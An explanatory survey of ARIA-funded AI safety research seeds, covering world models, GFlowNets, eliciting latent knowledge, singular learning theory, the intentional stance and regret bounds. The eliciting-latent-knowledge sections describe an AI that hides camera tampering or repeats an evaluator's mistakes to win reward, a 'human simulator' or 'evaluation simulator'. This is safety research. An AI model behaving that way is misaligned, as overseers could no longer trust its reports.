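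Martínez Suñé does not appear to have released SafePlanBench yet. The similarly named SafePlan-Bench, from *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), is by other researchers. It tests household-style robot agents and requires, among other things, that every action be safe in the situation where the robot takes it.

### Models that people can read

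The remaining four seeds would turn knowledge or data into models that people can inspect. ARIA's list includes no results for any of them, and their titles are the main source of information about their aims.

Joar Skalse is investigating whether language models can write very large expert systems. An expert system draws conclusions from explicit facts and if-then rules, so a person can trace any conclusion back to the rules behind it. Writing the rules by hand is slow. A language model could write far more of them, but nobody could read them all, so mistakes could go unnoticed, such as a rule for prescribing penicillin that leaves out allergies. Contradictions are also dangerous, because in classical logic two contradictory rules let a system derive any conclusion.

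Sam Staton, Nikolay Malkin and Younesse Kaddar at Oxford are working on probabilistic programs, which include random choices and can serve as world models. In the water-tank example, such a program could pick each minute's temperature rise at random instead of giving only a range. "Synthesis" means that a computer writes the programs, looking for ones that fit the data. Many programs may fit, and the team would use a GFlowNet to choose among them. A GFlowNet builds objects step by step and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to its score (*Looking Backward*, 2024).

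Suppose three programs fit the tank data. One with a steady heater scores 6, one whose heating depends on the water level scores 3, and one whose heater sometimes malfunctions scores 1. If the GFlowNet first decides whether to include malfunctions, it leaves them out 90% of the time, because the programs without them have a total score of 9 and the program with them scores 1. When it leaves them out, it picks the steady heater with probability 6/9, so that program appears 60% of the time overall. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) calls these totals "flows", and each step's probability is its share of the flow.

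A search for the single best program would return the steady heater every time. The GFlowNet would produce the malfunctioning heater about once in ten tries, which might prompt an engineer to check that the controller is safe in that case too. But the scores reflect the data, so a fault that has never occurred may get a score close to zero. Training also gets the proportions only approximately right and can easily miss rare programs. The team does not appear to have published results from the project.

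Malkin shares another seed, Extraction of Structured Knowledge from Language for Scientific Discovery, with Henry Gouk at the University of Edinburgh. Such a project could, for instance, turn scientific papers into a map of which factors affect which, so that a scientist could inspect and correct each link. But the software might mistake a correlation for a cause, and even a perfect extraction would repeat the errors in the papers.

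Vehbi Deger Turan of the forecasting platform Metaculus holds the seed SCRY-AI, short for "Self-operating Calculations of Risk for Yielding Accurate Insights". If a specification caps the probability of harm, somebody has to calculate that probability, and the title suggests automating such calculations. A readable calculation would break a risk into steps that people can challenge separately. For example, an attacker who has to get past three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would succeed 0.1% of the time if the failures are independent. If one stolen password opens all three, the attacker could succeed up to 10% of the time.

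## What do the seeds on the theory of agents and learning try to do?

The other six seeds study the AI system itself: what it has learned, why training produced that result, and when it makes sense to describe it as having beliefs and goals. As with the applied seeds, only a paper's authors and subject matter connect it to a grant.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Francis Rhys Ward holds the seed Formalising and Mitigating the "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" Problem. The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video people would rate best. But a series of actions could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.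 To predict the video correctly, the AI must have taken the tampering into account. The owner sees only the video, and would like to ask the AI what really happened.

An obvious method is to train the AI on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope it stays honest in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that would give the same answers to every easy question. A "direct translator" puts the AI's understanding into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

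Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a formal definition. Their paper closely matches the seed's title, although it does not mention the grant. They represent the AI's environment as a graph in which arrows show what affects what, including the AI's answers and its reward. A fact that the developers cannot observe has no arrow to the reward, because they cannot reward an answer by comparing it with something they cannot see. A solution is a training strategy that produces an AI with three properties:

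- It can answer questions about the value of any variable in the environment.
- It is "robustly capable", meaning that it earns the highest expected reward under any change in conditions.
- It is honest.

An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the AI considers no other answer more probable:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations), for every alternative y′

The probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken call and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer. This suggests that rewarding true answers is a way to get honest ones.

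The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are true. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 programs and trains an AI to label them correct or incorrect. Five contain a subtle bug that the engineer always misses and the AI can detect. An honest AI agrees with the engineer 95 times, but one that predicts the engineer's opinion agrees 100 times and gets more reward. The first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI becomes an "evaluation simulator". If the engineer instead makes no mistakes on the 100 programs, both AIs score 100, so the scores give no reason to prefer the honest one. The two will disagree only later, on code that fools the engineer.

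The impossibility theorem covers this error-free case. It shows that any training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable AIs may produce the simulator, but not that it will. Real training is rarely indifferent, since it tends to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. A method that examines the AI's internal workings could also distinguish between such solutions. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour in training alone, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Christiano and colleagues had already tried to make training favour the direct translator, and found a counterexample to each of their proposals.

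Other researchers are looking for ways around the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This still relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator it never had in training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that separates statements of fact from statements about what a person would say, so that a user can ask for the fact. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. But the predictor could still hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

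Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, so the "mitigating" half of the seed's title remains open. They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. But an AI might use concepts that people have no equivalent for, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, which Ward wrote with Jack Foxabbott and Rohan Subramani, provides mathematics for agents with different models of the same world. It appeared in March 2025, the month ARIA planned to make its decisions, so the work almost certainly predates the grant.

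### Which solution does training favour?

If two possible AIs score equally well, which one results depends on the training process's "inductive bias", its tendency to favour some solutions over others. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to explain that tendency. Daniel Murfet of the research organisation Timaeus holds the seed Singular Learning Theory for Safe AI Agents.

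The theory describes an idealised learner. Instead of settling on one value for each of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it spreads its belief over all possible values using Bayes' rule. Each region of values around a good solution has a "free energy" of approximately

F = nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the solution's average error on them.
- λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is, in the sense of how precisely the parameters have to be set.
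- log is the natural logarithm.

The learner's belief in a region is proportional to e^(−F), so it favours low free energy. In other words, it trades accuracy against complexity.

The value of λ depends on how fast the error grows around the solution. Suppose a model has a single parameter w whose best value is 0. If the error is w², the learner's total belief in the region is proportional to the integral of e^(−nw²), which shrinks like n^(−1/2) as the data accumulate. Minus the logarithm of this grows like ½ log n, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the integral shrinks like n^(−1/4) and λ is 1/4. The error w⁴ is flatter near zero, staying below 0.0001 when w is within 0.1 of zero, compared with within 0.01 for w².

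In standard statistical models, every parameter contributes 1/2, so λ is half the parameter count. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their parameters barely affect the output. For example, suppose two parameters a and b affect the output only through their product, which should be 0. The error is (ab)², so if b is 0, the error stays 0 whatever the value of a. Here λ is 1/2, whereas a standard model with two parameters would have a λ of 1.

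The formula also predicts sudden changes during learning. Suppose a complex solution's average error is 0.02 lower than a simple one's, but its λ is 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, the simple solution's extra error adds 20 to its free energy, while the complex solution's extra λ adds 69, so the learner favours the simple one. After 10,000 examples, the figures are 200 and 92, so the learner favours the complex one. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples. It can be abrupt because the learner's belief in a solution depends exponentially on that solution's free energy.

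Earlier studies cited by Murfet's group found jumps in λ during the training of small networks that compress data and of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning. Murfet is a co-author, and the move from prediction to agents fits the seed's title. The paper replaces the error L with regret, the difference between the reward an agent can expect and the most it could have expected.

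They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In one set-up, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The mouse's behaviour developed in three stages. At first it moved up or left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Each time the stage changed, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts.

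In the first stage, λ was about 28 across 25 training runs, which is tiny for a network with 15 convolutional layers and many thousands of parameters. During the last stage, λ drifted down again, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The network was evidently developing a simpler way to do the same thing, and tests of its behaviour would not have revealed this change.

The main objection is that engineers train networks with gradient descent, not Bayes' rule. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that its exact relationship to their idealised learner is an open problem. They respond by using the theory to make predictions and testing them. The predictions held here, but in a very simple environment where the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. A rise in λ also shows only that the mouse has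 learned something more complex, so the researchers had to examine its behaviour to find out whether it was seeking the corner or the cheese.

The formula makes Ward's problem more precise. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator with the same training error have equal first terms, so the idealised learner would favour whichever has the lower λ. If the simulator had the lower λ, more data of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for it.

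### Can AI learn as people do?

People have inductive biases too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 8, most would say 16, although n² − n + 2 also fits and gives 14. The Human Inductive Bias Project, run by Chris Pang at Meridian, is presumably about such preferences, but ARIA's list gives no method or data for it. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, includes a project plan of the same name. It describes the hope behind the wider field, which is that understanding how people learn trust, honesty and a willingness to accept correction might help AI systems learn them too. The long-term aim given in the entry is a theory of learning that covers both humans and AI.

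Related work in the entry aligns the way AI systems represent images with the way people represent them. A project could give people and AI systems the same few examples and record how each generalises, as in the number sequence. It could then change the AI's training until its answers matched theirs.

Human learning is a questionable standard, however, since it also produces liars. An AI could match people on every test and still differ in situations the tests left out, which is the difficulty Ward's theorem describes. The best reply is that if researchers found out which conditions lead people to become honest, they could try to reproduce only those conditions.

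### What does behaviour reveal about structure?

ARIA's list identifies Alfred Harwood's seed only by the name of the organisation, Dovetail Research. Harwood has a physics doctorate on feedback loops in quantum mechanics and became interested in agents through a research camp in 2024, according to *Contributors*, a page of short biographies. Dovetail runs a fellowship in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they work. One fellow who joined in November 2025 set out to extend earlier results on which agents must contain a model of the world, and to define "world model" more generally. ARIA's list does not show whether the seed pays for the fellowship.

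A system's behaviour doesn't fully determine its internal structure. A program that reasons about 40 yes-or-no inputs could behave exactly like a table that lists a response to every combination, but the table would need about 1.1 trillion entries. A much smaller system that responds well to every combination must be exploiting some regularity in the problem. Mathematicians can try to prove what that regularity is and how the system has to represent it.

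Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. An AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings might learn that the wind gauge has jammed. To keep giving the best answers, it would have to infer the wind from the temperature and rainfall, so it would need to know how wind is related to both. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that adapts optimally to every such change must have learned the cause-and-effect structure of its environment.

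The theorem also applies to agents that adapt imperfectly, as all real systems do. If the agent's regret is at most a small amount δ under every change, the errors in its model are at most proportional to δ. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only decisions that affect nothing in the environment except the reward, so it applies to a weather reporter but not to a robot moving boxes. Later work has partly removed this restriction. The potential benefit for safety is large. If a capable agent must contain a world model, researchers know there is one to look for, though the theorem does not show where it is or how to read it.

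### When does a machine have beliefs and goals?

Ward's definition of honesty assumes that an AI has beliefs. Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI, the seed held by Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Nathaniel Virgo, concerns when that assumption is justified. The terms come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Making the “stance” explicit* says that someone taking the physical stance explains a neural network's output by tracing which neurons fired, while someone taking the intentional stance explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett's design stance lies in between and appeals to function, as when someone predicts a thermometer's reading from its purpose, which is to track temperature.

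One mathematical way to connect the physical and intentional stances is to assign a belief to each physical state of a machine and check that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Virgo and Biehl had worked on this approach before the seed. For example, a dial moves up one notch when a coin lands heads and down one when it lands tails. The coin favours either heads or tails, and the favoured side comes up three times in four. Position k on the dial represents odds of 3ᵏ to 1 that the coin favours heads. Under Bayes' rule, each head multiplies these odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, which matches the dial's movement. Position 2 therefore represents a 90% belief that the coin favours heads. If the dial jams there, the interpretation fails, because another head should raise the odds from 9 to 27.

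For the machine to have goals as well, its actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and some set of payoffs. Suppose the dial sounds an alarm to signal a heads-favouring coin at position 2 and above, but not at position 1. It then behaves like an agent for which a false alarm is between three and nine times as bad as a missed alarm.

But the same machine can support several descriptions. If the coin's preferred side came up only two times in three, the dial would fit a description with odds of 2ᵏ to 1 just as well. Even a stone can be described as a reasoner that considers all evidence irrelevant and so never updates its beliefs. A defender can accept this and ask which machines can be described as learning something. The dial can, provided that somebody specifies what kind of coin it is tracking, but the stone cannot.

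Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021). People worry that an AI will do something new and dangerous because it has the wrong goal. But if "having a goal" only means that attributing one predicts behaviour well, then having a goal cannot explain why the prediction should hold in new situations. Combining the stances may answer this. The dial will keep behaving like a Bayesian reasoner because its mechanism moves one notch each time, and an engineer can inspect that mechanism to find where it jams.

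### Guarantees for an agent smaller than its world

Vanessa Kosoy's seed at CORAL, Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda, aims to provide mathematical guarantees for agents that learn. Its central tool is the regret bound, a proof that, in every environment of a given class, an agent will lose at most a certain amount compared with the best available strategy.

In a classic example from learning theory, a forecaster has 100 rules for predicting the weather. Each day, the forecaster picks a rule at random, with odds that favour the rules that have done best so far, and receives an error score between 0 and 1. With suitable odds, the forecaster's expected total error over 10,000 days exceeds that of the best single rule by at most √(½ × 10,000 × log 100), or about 152. This holds for any weather, even if all 100 rules are wrong.

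That last property matters for AI. A standard Bayesian learner assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly. An agent acting in the real world cannot hold such a hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated. To address this, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism before the seed. It allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The agent considers every probability distribution that fits the description and plans for the worst one. The water-tank model, in which the heater adds between 1 and 4 degrees a minute, is a simple example of a partial description. If the description is true, a regret bound can guarantee that the agent will learn to do nearly as well as the plan with the best worst-case result.

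Trial and error cannot reliably teach an agent to avoid mistakes it cannot undo. Suppose an agent faces two doors that look the same. One leads to a reward, and the other locks permanently behind the agent. Either door may be the trap, and staying put forgoes the reward, so no agent can guarantee low regret. Kosoy's earlier work dealt with such traps by letting the agent consult an advisor who knows how to avoid them. This restores the guarantee, but only for dangers that the advisor recognises.

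Another part of the agenda concerns which hypotheses an agent should treat as simple. A common theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Manifund's *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta* describes another researcher's plan to look for a more useful measure by building on Kosoy's recent work on "frugal compositional languages".

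Even a strong regret bound guarantees good performance only on the reward used to define regret. In the code-review example, the reward is agreement with the engineer, so the AI that repeats the engineer's mistakes has zero regret. An agent could therefore satisfy the bound while behaving in the way Ward's seed is meant to prevent, unless it also learns what the engineer would want to know.
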